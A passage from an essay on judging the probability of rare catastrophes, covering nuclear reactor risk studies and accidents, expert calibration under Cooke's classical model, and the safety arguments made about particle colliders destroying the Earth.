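On March 28, 1979, about half the core melted in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators had stopped, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut the flow back.

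WASH-1400 had identified the right kind of accident. Reactor designers and regulators had worried most about a large pipe breaking, but in the pressurized-water reactor that the study analysed, leaks half an inch to two inches across contributed most to the risk of a meltdown. They accounted for about 1 melt in 50,000 reactor-years, compared with 1 in 330,000 for large breaks. Nobody could have learned that small leaks were the greater risk by counting meltdowns, because none had happened. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect what the study had found about small leaks and human error.

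The study was much weaker on operators' actions. Its event trees covered whether the emergency cooling would work, but at Three Mile Island it worked until the operators turned it down. The review had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

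American plants had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the true risk had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 2%. One accident cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that the plants of the 1970s were more dangerous than the study's central estimate implied.

### The flooded generators at Fukushima

The sequence that begins with a loss of grid power occurred at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, leaving only one of the 13 emergency generators able to supply power. Some of the others had stayed dry, but the switchgear that distributed their power was under water. Three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

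If 12 generators each failed independently 1 time in 100, all would fail together once in 10²⁴ emergencies. The actual failures were not independent, because a high enough wave reaches every basement. Suppose such a wave comes once in 1,000 years on average and always leaves the reactors without power. The chance of losing all power is then at least 1 in 1,000 a year, however many generators the basements contain. That is 20 times the figure WASH-1400 gave for core melts from all causes combined. The other probabilities in the sequence change too. The team had used ordinary outages to estimate the chance of restoring the grid within an hour, but after a great earthquake it took days.

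WASH-1400 argued that the risk from waves was negligible because coastal plants must be able to withstand the largest waves expected. The study covered American plants, so Fukushima does not refute its figures, but the argument depends on the expectation being right. Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters. The reactors stood on ground 10 meters above the sea, and the water reached about 15 meters.

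Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the few events that could disable many safety systems at once, and recommended dealing with each such event directly. For a tsunami, this requires knowledge of the sea floor more than of reactors. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 carried far inland on the coast north of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric, which ran the plant, used a scenario by government seismologists to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters there. The company asked for further study and had built no higher defenses by 2011.

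### Counting reactor-years

The great advantage of counting accidents over analysing a design is that the record includes causes nobody thought of. The weakness is that serious accidents are rare.

Even a record with no accidents gives some information. With a chance *p* of an accident per trial, the chance of none in *n* independent trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

so after *n* trials without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the limit of about 12% for the shuttle after 24 safe flights.

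Rasmussen's team tried such a check. They counted almost 2,000 commercial and military reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, and inferred that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three gives a weaker limit, about 1 in 670. Most of those years came from naval reactors, and Lewis and colleagues questioned whether these were comparable to commercial ones. The largest commercial reactors had only about 300 reactor-years by 1978, which gives a limit of 1 in 100. Choosing between the two limits requires knowing how naval reactors differ from commercial ones.

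The world's power reactors had operated for roughly 21,000 reactor-years by 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's records. Three accidents melted much or all of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. The table shows how the estimated risk depends on what you count. The intervals assume that events occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), and the reactor-years are rounded.

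| Reference class | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, major accidents | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
| All reactors, badly damaged cores | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,800 |
| All reactors, major accidents and three smaller fuel melts | 6 | 21,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 1,600 |
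| Light-water reactors, major accidents | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 66,000 to 1 in 2,200 |
| American reactors, major accidents | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |
| All reactors since Fukushima | 0 | 6,000 | none seen | below 1 in 2,000 (rule of three) |

Fukushima can count as one accident or as three damaged cores. A government planning evacuations would probably count accidents, while an insurer of individual reactors might count cores. The second row's interval is too narrow because one tsunami destroyed all three cores, so they were not independent events. The third row adds partial melts at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, all in designs those countries no longer use.

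Light-water reactors, the most common type, use ordinary water both to cool the core and to sustain the chain reaction. This class excludes Chernobyl, for good physical reasons. In the Soviet design, power could rise when the cooling water boiled away, whereas in a light-water reactor, losing the water tends to stop the chain reaction. A statistician could not have learned this from the list of accidents. But after an accident, it is easy to find some difference between the machine that failed and the rest, and an analyst who excludes every failure on such grounds will have none left to count. Excluding Chernobyl is more convincing because Soviet engineers had seen a related fault in the control rods during tests in 1983, three years before the accident.

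The count for light-water reactors is compatible with WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a 19% chance of two or more in 16,000 reactor-years. If the risk had been ten times lower, as the industry suggested in its reply to Lewis, that chance would have been about 0.3%. The record is strong evidence against the lower figure, at least for the world's light-water reactors taken together.

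### Old reactors and new ones

Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated a rate of one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, based on four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years. They could find no official public list of nuclear accidents, so they used one compiled by the Guardian newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, and warned that more than one core melt could occur somewhere in the following decade. None has occurred since. With about 400 reactors operating, their rate gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a decade without a core melt, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that they were wrong.

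Because meltdowns are rare, Spencer Wheatley, Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted every event that cost at least $20 million. The rate of such events had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. But the costs had a very fat tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In their model, the chance that an event costs more than *x* falls roughly as 1/√*x*, so an event 100 times as costly is only about 10 times as rare. The average of past costs is therefore a poor guide to future costs.

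Engineers object that pooling accident counts from old and new reactors hides improvements. WASH-1400 made this argument in 1975, when it warned readers not to multiply its estimate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, since cars and aircraft had become safer as manufacturers gained experience.

In one reactor the study examined, two valves in a row separated cooling water at 2,250 pounds per square inch from pipes designed for 600. One valve could fail without anyone noticing. If the second then broke, the pipes would burst outside the containment building, giving radioactivity a direct path to the open air. Rasmussen's team calculated that testing the valves every month would make this accident about 20 times less likely. According to Lewis and colleagues, the affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. Because the accident had never happened, counting accidents could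 not have revealed the danger or shown that it had shrunk.

The objection is reasonable, but it leaves very little data for judging new designs. Westinghouse's analysis of its AP1000 reactor estimates the risk of core damage at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. Confirming that figure by the rule of three would take 6 million reactor-years without an accident. After 100 reactor-years without one, the record alone would rule out only risks above about 3% a year. Anyone who believes Westinghouse's much lower figure is relying on the fault trees and on the assumption that the analysts have found all the important common causes.

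Smaller failures can provide a check much sooner. If a melt requires three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, then the first two should occur together about 100 times for every melt. Stuck valves, failed generators and lost grid connections happen often enough to count, and engineers can compare their frequency with the numbers in the trees. Davis-Besse was a warning of this kind, as was a storm in December 1999 that drove water over the defenses of the Blayais plant in France and flooded safety pumps at two of its reactors. A statistician sorting events by cause might well file that storm under river flooding and the Fukushima wave under earthquakes. Recognising the storm as a warning of Fukushima requires knowing that both plants kept vital equipment in rooms that a single flood could fill.

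## Expert panels scored on their probabilities

WASH-1400 had to use specialists' estimates where failure records were unavailable. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the study as the first attempt to standardize the use of expert judgement. It revealed large differences of opinion and raised the question of how far to trust the uncertainty that each specialist reported.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2006) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary explosive, Substance P. It could wreck the planet, and a strong enough radio signal sets it off. Its discoverer has worked with it for thirty years and guesses that the threshold is about 4,000 terawatts. Pressed for a 98% interval, the discoverer is 99% sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000. When asked whether 10 terawatts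 could set off the explosive, the discoverer says that this is impossible.

The discoverer may know everything about Substance P and still give much too narrow an interval. People who start from a best guess tend to move outward until a value sounds implausible, and they usually stop too soon. According to Yudkowsky, WASH-1400 asked its specialists for intervals in the same way.

### How often the truth falls outside the range

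Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for 98% intervals on general-knowledge quantities, such as American egg production. About 20 of the 1,000 intervals should have missed the true value, but 426 did. After feedback and a long explanation of calibration, another group's misses fell only from 34% to 19%.

Specialists have made similar errors in their own fields. Yudkowsky cites a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If each range really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. But the engineers were all predicting the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled everyone. A study of doctors is stronger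 evidence because it covered 1,531 patients with coughs. The doctors gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing specialists before relying on them. He and two colleagues published it in 1988. It is called the classical model because it uses classical statistics to test each specialist's probabilities as a hypothesis.

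Analysts first write two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones a decision depends on, such as how toxic a new chemical is to humans, which nobody can measure in practice. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analysts know the answers or soon will, for example from a report that is about to appear. Most panels get about ten seed questions.

For each question, a specialist gives three numbers, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The specialist thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, an even chance of being below the middle number (the median), and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

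The analysts then count the share *s* of the true values that fell in each interval. For *N* seed questions, they calculate

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. If the specialist's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this quantity approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, or the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly.

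Suppose that four of ten true values fall outside a specialist's 90% ranges, two at each end, and the other six split evenly about the medians. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the calculation is

2 × 10 × (2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45)) ≈ 6.22

which gives a p-value of about 0.10. That is surprisingly lenient for someone who missed four times instead of once. The curve is only a rough guide with so few questions, and an exact count of the possible outcomes gives about 0.06. A simpler test that considers only the number of misses gives about 0.01. The model's test is less sensitive to narrow ranges because it also looks for other faults, such as medians that are consistently too low.

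| Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 |

The specialist with no misses in the table may simply have given very wide ranges. The model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question the analysts take an overall range that covers everyone's answers and the true value, with a margin of 10% at each end. If *w* is the share of that range that an interval takes up, the score for the question is usually

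Σ *p* ln(*p*/*w*)

On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score 0.04, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analysts average the scores over the questions.

A specialist's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Suppose three specialists have calibration scores of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.001, and information scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. The products are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.003. If the cut-off excludes the third specialist, the other two get 77% and 23% of the weight. Very narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by factors of thousands.

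Finally, the analysts use these weights to average the specialists' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead would be a mistake. If one specialist's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, where neither expects the answer to be.

### Panels on the effects of a reactor accident

In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission used this kind of questioning to study what would happen after a reactor released radioactive material. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives results for seven of the panels. The agencies weighted the specialists equally so that different groups would have equal influence. The table compares the calibration of the equally weighted forecasts with the calibration that performance weights would have produced.

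| Subject | Specialists | Seed questions | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Settling in rain | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transfer through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
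| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The comparison is biased towards the performance weights, because the analysts set them using the same seed questions. Even so, the equally weighted forecasts did badly on three of the seven subjects. For settling in dry weather, 13 of the 14 true values were above the panel's median.

Weighting the specialists could not produce a good result for the soil panel, because all four did badly. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data and attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck. The bad luck may have been in the choice of specialists, but calibrated specialists would score that low only about once in 10,000 tries. Or the questions may not have been independent, so that one wrong belief about soil led to many bad answers.

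The project also ran into a problem that fits Taleb's comparison well. None of the institutes that had built and maintained the computer models of how radioactivity moves through soil, plants and animals could supply anyone able to state how uncertain the models' transfer coefficients were. These numbers govern movement from one part to the next. The specialists could state the uncertainty of quantities that someone might observe, and the analysts worked backward from those answers to the coefficients. Knowing how to build the models was therefore not enough, but the analysts still needed the specialists' answers.

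### Three specialists in four fail

By 2006, analysts had run 45 scored panels with more than 500 specialists, on subjects from volcanoes to bank losses. Colson and Cooke report individual results for later panels. Of 320 specialists in 33 studies, 233 scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. If everyone had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have scored below 0.05. The count has since grown to 530 specialists in 49 studies, and about three-quarters of them scored below 0.05 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

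These figures are the best evidence so far for the weak reading of the carpenter passage. The specialists had good credentials and were answering questions from their own fields. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which specialists' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance.

But about 80% of the 33 panels had at least one specialist who passed, so there was usually someone worth listening to. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and seven of the nine specialists got no weight. Weighting all nine equally hardly changed the median estimates of the damage, but it made the ranges 34% wider on average.

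Across 49 studies, asking specialists for ranges and combining their full distributions improved best guesses more than scoring the specialists did. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the specialists' medians as a baseline. Its typical error was 1.46 times that of the median from an equally weighted combination of the distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median from a performance-weighted one.

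### Do the weights work on new questions?

Equal weighting came out best in only one of the 45 early studies, but these comparisons used the same "seed" questions that set the performance weights. A method that chooses its weights to fit certain answers should do well on those answers. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If either method were equally likely to win each study, there would be a 21% chance of performance weights doing at least that well.

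Cooke replied that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. If we weight the experts by how well their probabilities fit these results, they get equal weights, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If we remove one tail from the record, the expert who favors heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The test then uses these weights to predict the tail we removed. Removing a head biases the weights against heads in the same way.

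In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which he calculated would happen by chance about once in 800 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because the two comparisons in each study involve the same people. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Ignoring the ties, the probability of winning at least nine of 11 studies by chance is about 3%.

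Later tests used more data. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible division. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when the same test was later run on more studies. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng had earlier found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 of the early studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. They removed one question at a time, as Clemen had, and Colson and Cooke consider that test biased for the reason Cooke gave.

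Performance weights convincingly beat equal weights, winning in 42 of 49 studies, but they won by giving narrower ranges. On the new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. When there are ten seed questions, each test uses only two, which is too few to show clearly whether someone's ranges are too narrow. A government preparing for a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted range, because a range that is too narrow could leave it unprepared.

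Clemen also asked whether the scoring encourages specialists to give their honest opinion on each question. Cooke's scheme does so only on average over many questions, and he defended it with an example of two imaginary weather forecasters. Both spread their forecasts evenly between 5% and 95% over 1,000 days. Whatever chance of rain Forecaster A gives, it rains on exactly that share of the days given that forecast. For B, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. A standard score that grades each day separately gives B the better mark, 0.835 against 0.665, although B is badly calibrated.

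Cooke is right that such a score does not isolate calibration. But most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather listen to B, who states probabilities badly but knows much more about the weather. Calibration measures expertise in probability, so a panel chosen mainly for calibration could exclude someone like B.

### From ordinary questions to disasters

Performance on seed questions matters only if it predicts performance on the target questions. Cooke and Goossens accept that analysts usually can't check this, because they consult specialists only when they can't observe the answer themselves. Cooke and Goossens ask in return whether someone who was confidently wrong on every seed question should have as much influence as someone who was right.

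Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between specialists were just noise. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, creating panels with no consistent differences in skill. If the original differences were noise, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some specialists are better than others across a set of questions from their field.

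This skill does not seem to carry over to every subject. How well specialists do on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict how well they judge uncertainty in their own fields. This weakens the case for the strong reading, because it suggests that skill with probabilities depends partly on the subject.

Rare events require more extrapolation from the seed questions. In a Dutch study of flood defenses, the seed questions compared predicted and measured water levels about 2 meters above the baseline, while the target questions were about levels more than 3.5 meters above it. A specialist who is well calibrated for ordinary high water may not be for a flood higher than any in the measurements, just as the shuttle's flight record gave little direct evidence about O-rings at 31°F.

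The three quantiles also can't test very small probabilities. By the rule of three, a specialist would have to answer about 30,000 seed questions without a miss before analysts could be 95% confident that the truth falls outside the specialist's "1 in 10,000" limits no more than once in 10,000 questions. The limited evidence on extreme confidence is discouraging. In one experiment, volunteers judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would justify odds of only 9 to 1.

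### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

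Fire commanders meet both conditions. After a decade or more of real and simulated fires, they can recognise signs that a building is about to collapse. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his unit's assessments had almost no value.

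Rare disasters meet neither condition. At the historical rate of about one major accident in 7,000 reactor-years, someone who spends 40 years at one reactor has about a 0.6% chance of seeing an accident there. Forty years without an accident feel much the same whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in 10 million. The environment also changes, because engineers alter reactors after each accident. A probabilist gets no more practice with meltdowns than an engineer does, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to prefer the probabilist's intuition.

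Specialists get regular feedback about parts such as pumps and valves, so it makes sense to question them about the parts and combine their answers mathematically. But the combined result depends on which parts might fail together, and Cooke and Goossens consider such dependence perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in their field. They write that the common assumption of independence is "usually wrong, and sometimes seriously wrong".

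Cooke's method divides the work between specialists and analysts, but Yudkowsky would rather have both kinds of expertise in one person. He doubts that someone who has studied biases but can't read the equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases. Dependence is a good example of his concern. An analyst can ask whether two pumps might fail together, but may not know enough about the plant to ask whether both are in a basement that could flood.

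## Particle colliders: a safety argument and the chance that it is wrong

Reactor analysts can count failed pumps and stuck valves even when they have little evidence about meltdowns. Physicists had no comparable record to consult when people asked whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and nobody would survive such an accident to record it.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Most of the safety concern was about two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was preparing to switch on in 2008, mainly collides protons, at much higher energies. Both laboratories asked physicists to assess the danger beforehand.

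### Three ways to lose the planet

Brookhaven's director appointed a committee of four physicists. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three fears. One was that a collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the matter around it. Another was that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread through the universe at the speed of light.

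The committee spent most of its effort on the third fear, strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Matter that also contained many strange quarks might be more stable, and physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that such a strangelet might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

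This could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough to grow, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump were negatively charged. The committee considered each condition unlikely, and compared making a strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. But these were theoretical arguments about a kind of matter that nobody had seen. Two other physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, wrote that "the word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough".

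### Collisions in nature

Physicists therefore looked for evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space, some of which carry far more energy than any collider can supply. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official assessment, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors, so the equivalent of the whole experiment has already happened about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun.

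This argument supplies a reference class, but natural collisions differ from artificial ones in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces flies onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on and their motions cancel, so the product may be slow enough to stay on Earth. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, while a slow one might survive. A fast black hole with no electric charge would pass through the Earth and the Sun, so the Earth may have survived only because any dangerous objects left.

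The difference in speed does not matter for the decay of empty space, because the change would spread whether or not its source was moving. For strangelets, Dar and his co-authors looked for a place where nature works like a collider. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on in space and could leave a slow strangelet behind. New stars would sweep up such strangelets as they formed, then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so the limit for the whole experiment is

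2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven committee pointed out a remaining loophole. A strangelet might last long enough to start growing in a laboratory but decay in space before any star formed around it.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Black holes looked the least worrying of the three risks in 2000, because gravity between colliding particles seemed far too weak to make one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), string theory later undermined the reasons that Frank Wilczek, a member of the Brookhaven committee, had given for ruling out black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce them.

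Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, but nobody had observed the process directly. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on evaporation, while the 2008 report relied on a new argument from cosmic rays.

That argument came from Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They assumed that Hawking was wrong and worked out what would follow. Electric forces would stop most charged black holes inside the Earth, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones, so the survival of both bodies is good evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous. Stopping neutral black holes would take a denser body. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth,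 and a neutron star is denser still.

The rest of the argument depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap and together cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, and they used neutron stars as a further check.

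A probabilist might have found the gap in the original argument by asking whether cosmic-ray collisions were comparable to those in a collider. Closing the gap required physicists who knew what cosmic rays consist of, how a star's magnetic field deflects them, and how dense matter slows a black hole.

*The Black Hole Case* points out that even after the repair, the argument from white dwarfs depended on eight particular stars. Mangano also sat on the panel that wrote CERN's report, and four of its five members worked at CERN. The review was therefore largely internal, though that does not make the physics wrong.

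### A reassuring bound and 120 deaths

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the earlier assessments had interpreted their numbers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limit of 2 in 100 million by a world population of 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The limit that Dar and his co-authors called "safe and stringent" therefore allows an expected 120 deaths, not counting future generations. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limit with British rules for nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaled by the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that would kill everyone would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year.

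De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had presented the result, 120, as a forecast, but Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. The limit is the largest risk that the evidence from stars can't rule out. Dar and his co-authors had offered it as sufficient reassurance by itself, so Kent could fairly ask how much risk it left open.

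They had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk equaled their limit of 2 in a billion, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%, by the formula for repeated exposure.

The Brookhaven committee made a similar mistake with the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. In the first version of its paper, the committee said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the committee had considered only the case in which RHIC was certain to make a dangerous strangelet. In that case, under the assumptions behind the limit, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 on the Moon, which would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if RHIC's chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the chance of there being none would be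 *e*⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore compatible with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the reassuring descriptions and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It based its case for safety mainly on theory. Kent was troubled that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorization based on the revised paper.

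These mistakes strongly support the weak reading of the carpenter passage, because leading physicists understood the collisions as well as anyone did but misjudged what their own probabilities meant. The mistakes give less support to the strong reading, since another physicist corrected them.

### Survival as biased evidence

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified another weakness in the argument from cosmic rays. If cosmic rays destroyed 99% of planets like ours before anyone evolved on them, the inhabitants of the other 1% would all look back on billions of years without a disaster, just as we do. Our survival therefore can't show that such disasters are rare.

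The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked instead for objects whose destruction we would have survived to notice. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Nor have the distant planets that astronomers see crossing in front of their stars, and many stars are over 10 billion years old.

This does not work for the decay of empty space, because the decay would destroy us at the moment we first saw it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If such decay were common, few regions of space would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If a typical region lasted only 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be about 0.1%.

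They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven committee's figures, they took natural events to be at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in a collider, which gave an annual risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion.

Kent (2005) disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. Kent pointed out that most of the feared events can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If they strike at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for any given length of time, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence of how often they happen. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for the decay of space, where the objection has much less force. Kent also noted that under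 the committee's more cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

Physicists sometimes gave much smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain that such a number is the chance of disaster given that the argument behind it is sound, not the overall chance of disaster.

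Let *X* mean that the disaster happens, *A* that the safety argument is sound, and ¬*A* that it is flawed. The argument must be one or the other, so a disaster can happen in only two ways:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and ¬*A*)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

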